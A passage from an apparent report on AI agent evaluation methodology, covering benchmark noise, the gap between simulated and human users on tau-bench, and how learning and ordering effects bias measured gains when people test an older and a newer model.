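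Results on short tasks vary much less between runs. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, repeatedly ran tests at temperature 0 in which a model only has to write a correct function call. Between 0.7% and 2.7% of the results changed at least once. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in office software, found the largest variation on tasks that span several applications, where an early mistake can affect more of the later work. So a team can't rely on a noise figure from another benchmark, but it can measure its own by running the older model twice in both settings and treating the second set of runs as if it came from an upgraded model. The resulting interaction effect should be close to zero, and its distance from zero gives a rough idea of how large an effect chance can produce.

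Extra runs of the same task reduce this noise and show how consistent a model is, but they don't make up for having few tasks. Huang and colleagues give the example of two models that both succeed a third of the time over three runs. One solves every task in one of its three runs, and the other solves the same third of the tasks in every run. The second is far easier to build a pipeline on, but upgrading from the first to the second would not raise the average pass rate. In interactive use, the first might seem better, because a person can ask again.

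### How well simulated users stand in for people

Half of those 3,136 runs need a person, which is the main reason researchers use simulated users. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) compared human and simulated users, and noted that direct comparisons in interactive settings were still scarce. The evidence has improved since then, and it is unfavorable to simulated users.

Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks, and had 31 language models simulate the same customers. The agent, which was always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one of them.

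This may be because simulated customers write differently from people. In the transcripts, a simulated customer tends to open with a full name, an email address and an order number, while a person writes something like "I need help with a return". When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite and 1.0% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29.0% of people's messages. People also complained more when the agent got something wrong.

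A stronger model doesn't necessarily simulate users better. Zhou and colleagues combined several measures of resemblance to human users into an index from 0 to 100. One group of people compared with another scored 92.7, the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.0. Zhou and colleagues also used their findings to write a prompt to make GPT-5 mini act more like a person. Some of its habits became more human, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The trial covered only 50 tasks, and better prompts may exist. They cite one 2025 study in which simulators with a profile of the user agreed better with people's ratings, and another in which better assistants did not make better simulators.

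The choice of simulator also affects the agent's score. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model simulating the customer. The success rate was 67.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This nine-point difference is larger than many of the gains that people use these benchmarks to measure.

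People from four countries then took the customer's role in 18 of the tasks. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never solved in five runs with a simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on tasks it had solved in three of five. Part of the gap between 0% and 30.8% is to be expected, because the agent may have failed a task five times in a row by bad luck. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulated results were further off for the second group.

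In the four-cell experiment, a simulator that is too easy doesn't distort the interaction effect if it raises both models' scores equally, because the extra points cancel out. It does distort the effect if it helps one model more, which seems likely in some cases. For example, if the newer model is mainly better at coping with vague customers, a simulated customer who gives every detail in the first message would never test that improvement, and the measured interactive gain would be too small. Neither study can measure the size of this error, because neither ran an older and a newer agent with both people and simulators.

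Zhou and colleagues recommend a cheaper alternative to replacing simulators altogether. Researchers run the whole experiment with simulators, then have people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check that the conclusion is the same. For an upgrade, they check the gain as well as the success rate. The smaller set can't be very small, because if people do 50 tasks with each model, the standard error of the gain is about 10 percentage points unless pairing reduces it.

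### People who learn the tasks

Unlike simulated users, real people remember tasks they have already done. If someone fixes a bug with the older model and then repeats the task with the newer one, they already know where the bug is. Suppose this adds 10 points to the pass rate of whichever model comes second. If everyone uses the older model first, a true gain of 15 points appears as 25. Autonomous runs get no such bonus, so this adds 10 points to the measured interaction effect.

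People who try the same task with both models have an advantage on the second attempt. Having half of them start with each model cancels this advantage out of the measured gain, but only if it is the same size in both orders. Someone who has watched a strong model solve the task may get a bigger advantage than someone who has watched a weak one fail.

It is safer if nobody sees the same task twice. Seshadri and colleagues gave each participant four of the 18 tasks in random order, and Zhou and colleagues used three separate groups of people for the same tasks. However, different people then do the same task with the two models, and some people are better at it than others. Each person can do half of their tasks with the older model and half with the newer one, in random order and without knowing which is which, so that a skilled person raises both models' scores.

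People also get better at using a model with practice. If someone used to the older model gets only an hour with the newer one, the measured gain may be smaller than the gain the company would see after a month. In the image experiment by Jahani and colleagues, people found better prompts for the stronger model within ten tries, but a coding agent is much harder to learn to use than an image generator. A team can estimate the effect of practice by letting people work on spare tasks and plotting the gain against the amount of practice. If the gain is still rising when the experiment ends, the measured gain is probably too low.
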